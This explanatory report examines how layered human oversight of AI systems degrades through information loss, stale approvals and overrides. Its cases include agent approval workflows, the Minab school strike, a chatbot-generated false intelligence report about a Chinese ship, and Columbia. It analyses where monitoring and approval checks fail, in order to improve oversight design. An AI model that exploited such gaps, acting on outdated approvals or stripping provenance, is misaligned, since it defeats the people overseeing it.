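# Information loss and outdated judgements in layered human oversight of AI systems

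## What layered oversight is and how it degrades

*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In a small deployment, one person may do all of this. In larger organisations, oversight is usually layered, meaning that one person or program notices a problem, another assesses it, someone else decides what to do and another party carries out the decision. The quality of layered oversight depends on both how well each participant judges and what information passes between them, because a judgement that was correct when one participant passed it on can be incomplete or out of date when the next receives it.

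### Three ordinary chains

Companies and public bodies run security operations centres, where software watches their networks for signs of intrusion and raises alerts. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort the alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate the complex or serious ones, and the most experienced staff, in Tier 3, handle major incidents and proactively search for threats. Managers sit above the tiers, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes documented disagreement between analysts and managers over priorities and how well the tools work.

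This report uses four terms to describe this chain and every other one. An *assessment* is a judgement about an AI system, its output or a proposed action that someone else will rely on. A *stage* is a person or program that receives an assessment, does something to it and passes it on. A *handoff* is the transfer of an assessment, and of responsibility for it, from one stage to the next. The *acting party* is the person or system that finally carries out or withholds the action. In the security centre, the alert is the first assessment, each tier is a stage, each escalation is a handoff, and the acting party is whoever disconnects the compromised machine.

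AI companies monitor their users in much the same way. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's policies and whether to refer the account to the police.

The second kind of chain belongs to AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by issuing commands and calling other software. Developers often make an agent ask a person before it does something risky. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Guardrails and human review*, describes the process. When an agent decides to cancel an order, for example, the software records a request for approval instead of executing the cancellation. A person or an automated policy then approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from its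 saved state. An agent can wait for hours, days or indefinitely, according to *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, documentation from Temporal, a company that makes software for long-running programs.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent does other work while it waits for approval. The system stores the complete request, including the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment, and restores it on approval so that the parameters cannot change. But the circumstances can still change; for example, an order may have shipped while the approver was asleep. Time limits on the review do not solve this problem. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to block the action if the review times out. This covers a reviewer who never answers, but an approval can still be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

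The reviewer's reply may also convey very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how 15 agent systems ask for approval while they run. Most ask about single commands or calls, and the simplest interfaces offer only "allow" and "deny". A reviewer using one of these interfaces can't make approval conditional on, for example, the backup being complete.

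The last chain starts with a decision-support tool, whose output passes through several professionals or officials before anyone acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. An AI tool marks suspected bleeding on a head scan, attaches a probability and can move the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist examines the images, accepts or overrides the tool's finding and signs a report. The doctor who requested the scan acts on that report, perhaps by calling a neurosurgeon. The requesting doctor and the neurosurgeon may not see the tool's probability score, and they learn of the radiologist's doubts only if the report mentions them. Military targeting, including the chain behind the 2026 strike at Minab, has the same general form.

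### Why organisations add stages

The most obvious reason for a separate sorting stage is volume. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that, at operational scale, security analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Senior investigators could not read them all, so Tier 1 closes or escalates each alert and handles most of the load. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), however, gives reported volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, but also puts the median organisation at roughly 100 and the largest environments near 1,000, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. A small team could probably read 100 alerts a day, so volume is a fairly weak argument for a separate sorting stage in a small organisation, though a strong one in a large organisation.

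Expertise is a better argument for the small organisation. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI system that scores recorded job interviews rates some applicants too low because it transcribes poor audio and unfamiliar accents badly. A hiring manager can judge whether one applicant's score is usable. A technician who watches the figures for whole groups can see that the system is treating one group differently, and a compliance officer can judge whether that pattern raises a fairness issue. Few people could do all three jobs well, and the technician needs a view across many cases that the hiring manager does not have.

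Organisations also separate duties so that the person who wants an action, or benefits from it, is not its only judge. The air traffic control example in the same framework calls for a clear separation between compliance and operational roles. On a smaller scale, OpenAI advises that, for authorised cybersecurity work, developers show the exact proposed action to a separate reviewer or policy component before the agent's tool runs.

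Accountability is a reason to add stages, but adding them can also weaken it. Named approvers and a record of their decisions let an investigator establish afterwards who decided what. But the European Union warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability. People may accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias), or assume that a colleague has checked it. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in the hiring example, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two formally designated overseers. There is still a good case for stages, but it has to be weighed against the drawbacks of the handoffs that each new stage adds.

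### A framework of linked layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* is the most systematic recent attempt to describe such arrangements. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and its 20 contributors come from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and related fields. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

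Their model has a task layer, which contains the AI system, its users and their organisation, and an oversight layer around it. The oversight layer usually divides further, into at least three parts:

| Layer | What overseers watch | What they can do | Example from radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, as they appear | Halt, change or override an output before harm occurs | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report |
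| Systemic | Patterns over many cases | Retrain or redesign the system, or change how people use it | A system designer detects declining accuracy and retrains the model |
| Compliance | Conformity with law and contracts | Enforce obligations, for example by requiring retraining | A hospital compliance officer acts on patient reports |

Overseers in every layer follow the same loop. They *monitor* the task, *assess the risk* against their goals, *decide* and *intervene*. The intervention changes the task layer, and the overseers monitor the effect and adjust. The layers connect when an overseer raises a flag to another layer about a risk they cannot handle themselves, or passes on information relevant to that layer's own assessment. For example, a radiologist who overrides one false finding may also report a run of them. A clinical safety officer then reviews the pattern, and the clinical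 lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the vendor.

Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring suffers when relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems", and they list effective communication across layers among the things a designer should provide. They also require that overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that an intervention be feasible at the time. But they don't specify how a message gets from one layer to another. Their model in effect assumes that a flag reaches the other layer with its meaning intact and while it still matters. It doesn't include a reply from the receiving layer, a time after which a decision lapses, or an estimate of what a report loses at each handoff.

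The feedback loop makes up for some of this. If the order to suspend a scanning tool goes missing, an overseer who keeps monitoring will notice that the tool is still running and can send the order again. This is adequate for a tool that reads scans all week, but not for a single irreversible action, where the first sign that the order never arrived may be the harm it was meant to prevent. The evidence for the framework is also limited to applications of its documentation template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. These exposed unclear roles and hidden dependencies but did not measure whether oversight improved.

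### Four failures that look alike

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's records. At 9:00 a reviewer approves its plan to delete an old customer database. At 10:00 the reviewer withdraws the approval. At 10:05 the agent deletes a database that the company still needed. The log lists the approval, the withdrawal and the deletion without further detail, so several quite different accounts of what happened are consistent with it.

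In one case, two database deletions were pending and the reviewer mistakenly cancelled the harmless one. Every program relayed the cancellation accurately, and the agent obeyed it. Faster delivery would not have helped, because the reviewer's assessment was wrong from the start. The remedy is to give the reviewer better evidence about what each database contains, or to add an independent second review.

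Alternatively, the reviewer may have been right and the message may have changed on its way to the agent. The reviewer wrote that the deletion must not go ahead until the finance department had confirmed the backup. A program that condenses messages for the agent turned this into a remark that the backup was worth checking. The agent found a backup file and went ahead. This is *information loss*, the disappearance or weakening of content such as a doubt, a source or a condition. Here the lost content was a *blocker*, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found in experiments on handoffs between AI agents that correctly recognising a constraint did not protect it during the handoff. A second reviewer's correct conclusion would have been lost at the same step. The company needs a record in which the condition has its own field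 and no later stage can rephrase it.

It is also possible that the reviewer and the wording were fine, but the agent read the approval at 9:58 and did not look again. The approval was sound at 9:00, given what the reviewer then knew, but by 10:05 it no longer fitted the overseers' current view. This problem is called *staleness*. An approval is not what *Approved Too Late* (2026) calls a "timeless Boolean", a yes that stays true for ever. Clearer wording in the withdrawal would not have helped, so the remedies concern time and delivery. The company can give approvals a *validity period*, after which the agent may not act on them. It can also make the agent check again immediately before the deletion, or require the agent itself to confirm that it has stopped.

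Finally, the withdrawal may have reached the operations manager at 10:01, complete and clear, but the manager, who had a noon deadline and the authority to proceed, told the agent to carry on. This is an override. Better messages or time limits would not prevent it, because the dispute is over who may overrule a reviewer, on what grounds, and whether the reviewer can appeal. Some overrides are justified, because reviewers raise false alarms and a chain in which nobody could set one aside would soon stop working. In this case the manager was wrong about the database, but a rule against all overrides would be a poor response.

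To tell these histories apart, an investigator needs to know what each stage sent, what the next one received, when each happened, and who made the final decision. Sometimes even good records are not enough. *Approved Too Late* audited four approval streams and found approvals in each that were invalid when used, but it could not tell which had expired and which the AI judge had got wrong in the first place.

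The same distinctions are central to a 2026 dispute. In February, according to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She was the user whose account OpenAI had closed the previous June without telling the police. According to O'Leary, the company did not identify credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral. If so, any failure lay in the original judgement or in the threshold. However, NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs in thirty complaints filed in September allege that investigators did find a credible threat and recommended a referral, but the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of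 that team had any part in the decision, and denied that public relations played a role.

By the time of O'Leary's letter, the June 2025 decision also no longer fit OpenAI's own standard, a point neither side dwells on. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its referral criteria several months earlier and that, under the new protocol, it would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The letter does not mention any new review of accounts that reviewers had handled under the old criteria. Lowering the threshold, setting a rule on who may overrule investigators, and reviewing old cases whenever the criteria change are separate reforms. Which of them could have mattered at Tumbler Ridge depends on how the assessment of that one account moved through the company, and the two sides give incompatible accounts of this.

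## Mapping the chain of judgements: two military cases of 2026

Outsiders can't trace how the assessment of the Tumbler Ridge account moved through OpenAI, but anyone who builds or audits a layered system needs to be able to trace assessments through it, preferably before anything goes wrong. The first step is to map the chain by listing its stages and answering the same six questions about each.

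### Six questions about each stage

1. What does the stage receive? The answer should be the literal content, such as "a score of 0.82 and a two-line summary", and not a label like "the alert".
2. What can it check against the source? The source is the thing the assessment is about, or first-hand evidence of it, such as the scan, the server log or a recent photograph of the building. Comparing a record with another copy of the same record doesn't count. Nor does a check that someone has permission to make but no time for.
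3. What does it produce? A yes, a ranking and a rewritten summary each leave out different things.
4. Which system holds the output? There may be several, and someone may later correct one copy and miss the others.
5. Who reads it? This means the people and programs that open it in the course of their work, usually a shorter list than those with access.
6. How would a later correction travel? Suppose the assessment turns out tomorrow to be wrong. The answer should name who would find out first, where they would record it, and what would then change in front of the acting party.

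In the case of the agent that deleted a customer database after its reviewer had withdrawn approval, suppose the reviewer receives the agent's plan, can open the database to check it, and writes a conditional approval in a ticketing system. Only the program that condenses messages for the agent reads the ticket. If the reviewer changes the ticket, the program picks this up on its next run, and the agent learns of it when it next reads its messages. Writing out this chain reveals two weaknesses that exist before anyone makes a mistake. The agent never sees the reviewer's own words, and nobody can say how long a withdrawal takes to reach it.

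The easiest place to start mapping is the action itself. The mapper asks what the acting party read immediately before acting, then where that came from, and so on back to the first observation. This shows how the chain runs in practice, which may differ a good deal from the procedure manual. But working backwards finds only what reached the acting party, so it would miss a warning that someone filed in the wrong system. The mapper therefore needs a second pass, which starts from the people best placed to notice that the facts have changed and follows what they write forwards until it reaches the acting party or stops. At Minab, only the second pass would have found the most important document.

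### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that had a base next door. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The US news outlet SAN cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children.

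Nearly everything publicly known about how the site became a target comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg's report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. CNN published a partly different account in July, citing three people familiar with the decisions. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and Bloomberg's sources said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had not published the report by late September, and no release has come to light since.

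Retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, for instance, attributes Bloomberg's findings to more than two dozen officials familiar with the matter. In Bloomberg's article, those people described targeting procedures or supplied background. The account of the investigation comes from a separate group of unstated size.

The school building had once been part of the base. According to SAN, satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times dates the completion of the walls and entrances to about 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. These were commercial images, so a planner who spent a few minutes on a recent one could probably have recognised the building as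 a school.

At least one analyst noticed changes to the site and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. On the map, this stage does well on the first three questions, since the analyst had good evidence, could check it and wrote down what it showed. It fails on the others because target planners did not read the remarks there, and the remarks had no route to the record that planners did read. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that reviews of the building in later years also left the main database unchanged. If that is right, the organisation had no dependable way to turn observations into corrections, which is a wider problem than one misfiled note.

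The main database therefore kept the site's old classification. Such an entry is an assessment that stays in force until somebody changes it. In the weeks before the war, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, entered the site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System. Maven is Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs for military planners and commanders. Its output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day of the war.

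Maven also sped up targeting. Staff had traditionally taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but people involved in the investigation said that much of this work now took several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The accounts do not quite establish that the hours saved had been spent on checking. The work that shrank included judging how well each target served the operation's objectives, which a planner can do without looking at a photograph. But the faster pace certainly left less time for anyone to become curious about an entry.

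The military calls the sequence from intelligence to attack the "kill chain". By doctrine it involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, so the strike had many stages. But a lawyer who asks whether a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target will get the answer yes, and that answer is reliable only if the site was correctly classified as a Guard facility.

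The chain lacked a civilian-harm review, which might have started from different evidence. Civilian-harm teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess whether non-combatants are present. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although SAN notes that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the staff would not have been enough without also including them in planning.

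Put together, the accounts give the following map, in which several entries are still unclear.

| Stage | What it received | What it could check against the site itself | What it produced, and where that went | Route for a later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, 2019 | Evidence of changes at the site | The changes themselves | Remarks in a system that did not feed targeting | None to the main database |
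| Main database | The old military classification | Nothing; it holds what analysts enter | A site record, which went into Maven | An analyst has to update the record |
| Central Command staff using Maven | The record, with its old classification | Unclear; some expected Maven to catch stale data | A recommended first-day target, for reviewers and commanders | Unclear |
| Civilian-harm team | Nothing | Civilian presence, if it had reviewed the target | Nothing | None |
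| Senior officers | The proposed target and, in CNN's account, a warning about old data | They could have waited for a fresh review | Approval for the strike list | Unclear |
| Launch crews | The approved target | Unclear | The strike | Unclear |

### Two accounts of the warning

In the investigators' account, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, the correction never reached the people later in the chain, who worked from a record they had no specific reason to doubt. CNN's July report places more blame on the commanders. According to the summary in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets carried alerts that the intelligence needed re-verifying, and commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. *Culisele atacului american*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, adds from the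 same report that, because of these warnings, a senior officer had to approve a site before it could go on the strike list. Two of CNN's three sources said that the commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If the investigators' version is complete, the judgement behind Minab was outdated and nobody in a position to act knew it. If CNN is right, there was also an override. In that case, the chain's safeguard worked until it reached the officer, who had the authority to proceed and did so.

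The accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern two different messages. The analyst wrote that this particular site had changed, while the alerts marked a record as old, which was true of a great many records that week. One message could have gone missing while the other arrived, and CNN reports both failures. One of its sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected changes to the compound, but that this finding never reached the main targeting database or the decision-makers.

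According to the investigators, staff expected Maven to flag stale information, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of a platform that already displayed such warnings. The alerts may have appeared in a different program, or only to the senior officers who had to sign. The public accounts don't establish whether the platform in CNN's report was Maven itself or a system that fed it. The Pentagon could resolve this by publishing which alerts were attached to the Minab record, who opened them and when.

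Reports also differ on the age of the information. CNN's sources said that the records for many targets, including the Revolutionary Guard facility beside the school, were more than ten years old. The Free Press Journal mentions a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2017 and 2018 already showed the walls and the football pitch. The mistake was therefore either using imagery older than reported or failing to recognise the school in it.

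What a designer should fix depends on which account one accepts. If the analyst's note was lost, the obvious remedy is to connect the analyst's system to the main database. That would do less about officers who were ready to approve a target despite an alert that its data were old. For them, the organisation needs a rule on who may override such an alert, and after what minimum check. Still, the note might have succeeded where the alert failed, because "There appears to be a school here" gives an officer a reason to stop one particular strike, while an officer in a hurry can dismiss "this record needs review" on hundreds of entries.

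According to CNN, the record was still out of date on the day of the strike because analysts were rushing to update entries for thousands of targets and could not finish. Antena 3 reports that they began with the targets they thought forces would hit first, which were mostly mobile ones and those that most threatened American troops. Fixed sites came later. This order made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change over ten years. The ordering also failed by its own standard, because the Minab site was on the target list for the first day.

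### Who was supposed to notice

It is not clear why some Central Command staff thought Maven would catch stale or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson, cited in the Los Angeles Times, denied that the company was responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the firm's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

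Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, held the military responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he sees no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. United Nations investigators made a similar legal finding, that the US had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. The Defense Department declined to comment on their report.

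Both of these positions assign the check to the military, and the contract left little doubt about this, but some of the staff believed otherwise. A map that lists only official duties would miss this, so it helps to ask the people at each stage which checks they think someone else, or some program, has already made. If people at two stages each say the other stage makes a certain check, nobody is making it.

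Palantir has since changed the software. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said this had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures. The change brings Maven closer to what the staff had assumed it was. It is less certain that the change would have saved the school. Maven could not have found the 2019 note without access to the system that held it. It might have flagged the age of the record, but in CNN's account, commanders were already setting aside warnings of that kind.

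### The report about a Chinese ship

In the second case, from the same war, people stopped the chain in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

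The Israeli news site Ynetnews relays CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and put it into a chatbot. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. It combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

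The second use of AI was only for formatting, but an official format can make readers less cautious. Most people know to be a little careful with an answer they recognise as a chatbot's, but an official report carries the authority of all the earlier reports in that format. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, this one was "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate.

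The finished report had lost the *provenance* of its claims, the record of where each claim came from, who or what produced it, and when. A reader could not tell that a language model had supplied the central claim, or which parts came from the manifest and which from the model's own inference. If the chatbot had hedged, the hedging could have been lost in the same step, since uncertainty is often lost in handoffs.

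The analyst is the first stage and the best placed to make a check, with access to both the manifest information and the chatbot's conclusion. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the interpretation was wrong, and that nothing is known about what verification the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. The commanders, who come next, received the conclusion in a trusted format. They could have tested it only by asking for the underlying material, and the format gave them no particular reason to ask. The boarding team was the acting party. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air by the time anyone examined the conclusion more closely.

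Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found first that a chatbot had produced its contents, and then that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

Human oversight worked here in one sense, because someone went back to the evidence and had the authority and time to halt the operation. But it is unclear from the accounts who asked for the second look or why. It may have been a routine step before any armed boarding, in which case the chain had a real safeguard at its end, but it is equally possible that one uneasy officer asked for it. US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

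The time needed to prepare the boarding also helped. Aircraft, boats and people have to be moved into position before a ship can be boarded, and doubts can surface in the meantime. The correction also had only a short way to travel, from the officials who found the error down a line of command already in contact with the teams. If the same report had supported an action that took minutes to carry out, the same scrutiny could have come too late.

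This story, too, rests on unnamed sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the vessel was carrying. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented a weapons programme or misread an ambiguous item that a human analyst might also have misread. Better provenance would have helped in either case, but in the second the model would seem a less unusual source of error.

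### A lost correction and a lost origin

At Minab, somebody in the organisation had noticed the truth, but it was lost in the chain. In the ship case, nobody is reported to have reached a correct finding. A false finding entered at the first stage and gained credibility at the second because its origin was no longer visible.

The two cases therefore call for different remedies. If the ship report had said that a chatbot drew the conclusion from a cargo manifest, someone would probably have checked the manifest sooner. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, the target system did carry a similar warning, a notice that the data were years old, and commanders went ahead anyway. Connecting databases might have brought the analyst's note to the planners in time, but it would not have helped with the ship unless another system held a contrary record of the cargo.

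The two chains do share the weakness of presenting good and bad information in the same form. Standard formats are useful because a commander with hundreds of items to read can't learn a new layout for each, and a planner can't compare targets whose records have nothing in common. But they also make a recent, well-checked finding look the same as an old or doubtful one, unless the format has a place to record the difference and readers have a reason to look at it.

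The two cases differ most on the sixth question. The correction about the ship reached the boarding teams shortly before the operation, while the correction about the school had still not arrived after about seven years. If an organisation had asked in, say, 2022 how an entry in its own targeting database would change if the building had become a school, it could have discovered that the entry might not change. This would have required no advanced technology, only someone whose job was to ask and who had the patience to follow one entry through several systems.

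Neither case shows how often such chains work. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but the public does not know how many of the target records carried warnings about their age, or how many of the sites had changed. If commanders overrode several hundred warnings and only one site had changed, each warning was weak evidence, and the argument for heeding them depends on how terrible that exception was. If dozens of sites had changed, overriding the warnings looks far worse. One of CNN's sources said that the ship was not an isolated case, but gave no count. News reports also miss the errors that a colleague quickly corrects.

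Case reports are equally weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. It is unclear even from the investigators' account whether the civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. That review seems the stage most likely to have saved the school, because it would have looked at who was in and around the building.

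## Deciding how many stages to have and how they combine

As far as the public accounts show, most of the stages that handled the Minab target worked from a record, whereas the civilian-harm review would have used its own evidence. Whether an extra stage has its own evidence largely determines whether it improves a judgement or only adds another chance to damage it. Information theory makes this distinction precise.

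### Why relaying cannot add information

In the case of the company whose AI agent deleted a customer database, let X be the fact that matters, whether the company still needs the database. Let Y be a reviewer's report on that question, and Z a summary by a program that has seen only the report. Information theorists call this a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z, meaning that X can influence Z only through Y.

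They measure how much one quantity reveals about another by *mutual information*, written I(X; Y). This is the average amount by which learning Y reduces a person's uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The *data-processing inequality* is then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The summary can't reveal more about the database than the report did, no matter how capable the program that wrote it is. The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps everything in the report that bears on X. The same holds at every further handoff, so if each stage sees only the previous stage's output, the chain can preserve or lose information about the original facts but can't add any.

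The simplest case shows how fast the loss can grow. Suppose that each stage passes on a yes or a no, and that each one independently reverses the answer with probability e. The final answer is wrong if an odd number of stages reversed it. If the error rate so far is E, then after one more stage it is E(1 − e) + (1 − E)e, because either an existing error survives or a correct answer gets reversed. This makes the quantity 1 − 2E shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e at each stage, so the error after n stages is:

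(1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

| Stages | Final error if each stage errs 10% of the time | Information left, out of 1 bit | Final error if each stage errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 2% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.20 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 33.6% | 0.08 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.01 | 16.8% |

The error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Information disappears faster than accuracy. After five stages that each err 10% of the time, the answer is still right about two times in three, but only 8% of the original bit remains. The last column shows that five careful stages do slightly better than one careless one, so an organisation that cannot remove stages may gain as much by improving the handoffs.

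The formula is a little optimistic for warnings in real chains. It allows a second error to cancel the first, but a warning that one stage drops seldom reappears by accident at the next. If each of five stages drops a warning 10% of the time and no stage restores one, the warning survives 59% of the time. Experiments on handoffs between AI agents have found that constraints weaken along the way.

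### When an extra stage does help

The inequality applies only when each stage sees nothing but what the previous one sent. A stage that opens the database itself can learn about X without relying on Y, so the limit does not apply to it. The same is true of a stage that has relevant knowledge of its own, such as an accountant who remembers that the auditors will want those records in March.

Separate reviews can be much more accurate than reviews done in sequence. Suppose three reviewers each examine the database separately, each errs 10% of the time, and the company follows the majority. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the same three people work in a line, each relying on the previous person's answer, the final answer is wrong 24.4% of the time. Even two separate reviewers are useful. When they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. They disagree in 18% of cases, which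 shows the company where to look more closely. It can't get this information from a line of relays.

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which can easily be false when AI prepares the material. Suppose all three reviewers read one AI summary instead of the database. The summary is wrong 10% of the time, and each reviewer misjudges it another 10% of the time. The majority is now wrong in about 12% of cases, and adding more reviewers who read the same summary cannot bring this below 10%, because they all share its errors. A log would still record three separate approvals. The same problem arises when reviewers consult different copies of one outdated record, or when several instances of one language model read the same text.

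A stage that only condenses or routes information can still be useful because it saves the next reader time, but nobody should count it as a check. A forty-page incident report may contain everything a manager needs, yet a manager with ten minutes will learn more from a good half-page summary, even though the summary contains less information about the incident. The inequality limits how much information a message contains, not how much of it a busy person takes in.

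A designer can use the mapping question about source access to test each stage of a chain. If a stage can't reach the source and has no relevant knowledge of its own, the designer can give it access, treat it as a relay and keep it as accurate as possible, or remove it.

### Why people pass on conclusions without the evidence

Human reviewers more often pass on a conclusion without the grounds for it than turn a yes into a no at random, which they rarely do. James March and Herbert Simon called this *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and communicates the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can't easily check the inference and has to judge it mainly by how far they trust the person who made it. The report about the Chinese ship is an extreme example, since its readers did not know that a chatbot had drawn the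 inference. March and Simon also saw that absorbing uncertainty gives a person influence, because everyone later in the chain treats that person's conclusions as facts.

Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), later argued that officials who depend on their superiors for promotion have reason to report what those superiors want to hear and to play down whatever reflects badly on themselves. Small distortions accumulate as reports move up the hierarchy. With seven levels there are six handoffs, and if each official passes on half of what arrives, one sixty-fourth of the information reaches the top. That would be tolerable if every official passed on the most important half, but officials who want promotion may leave out important information that reflects badly on them.

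Downs's remedies included giving two officials overlapping responsibilities and letting senior people bypass the levels between themselves and the work. Both fit the information-theoretic argument, since they give senior people a second route to the facts. He also described superiors who correct for a subordinate's known bias. This is riskier, because a manager who has learned to discount an alarmist subordinate's warnings will also discount the accurate ones.

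The best-documented example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch that January. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their analysis on slides. The title of a crucial slide suggested that the test data erred on the safe side, but its last lines contained the qualification that the foam was far outside the range of the tests. The engineers put the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 for the test piece. A manager who had heard the briefing then summarised it aloud for the people running the mission.

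The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that key explanations and supporting material were lost as information moved up from analysts through middle managers to senior leaders. The board wrote that a senior manager could easily have read one of the slides without realising that it concerned a threat to life. Such losses can happen without anyone lying. Engineers had also asked for images of the wing in orbit, which would have provided direct evidence that no summary could replace, but managers did not obtain them.

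Defenders of filtering reasonably reply that leaders could not function without it. A mission manager can't redo every engineer's calculations, and a commander can't study the files on a thousand proposed targets. March and Simon themselves regarded the limits of human attention as a main reason organisations take the form they do. Simon later wrote that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. If every stage passed on everything, the important doubt would reach the top but go unread among hundreds of pages.

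This justifies leaving out a great deal, but not what was left out of the Columbia analysis. One sentence would have been enough to say that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the test. A sensible filter shortens the material but keeps the few facts that could change the decision, along with a way to reach the rest. This is difficult because whoever does the filtering has to know which facts those are, and the people best able to tell are often several handoffs away from the person deciding.

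### Who has to agree

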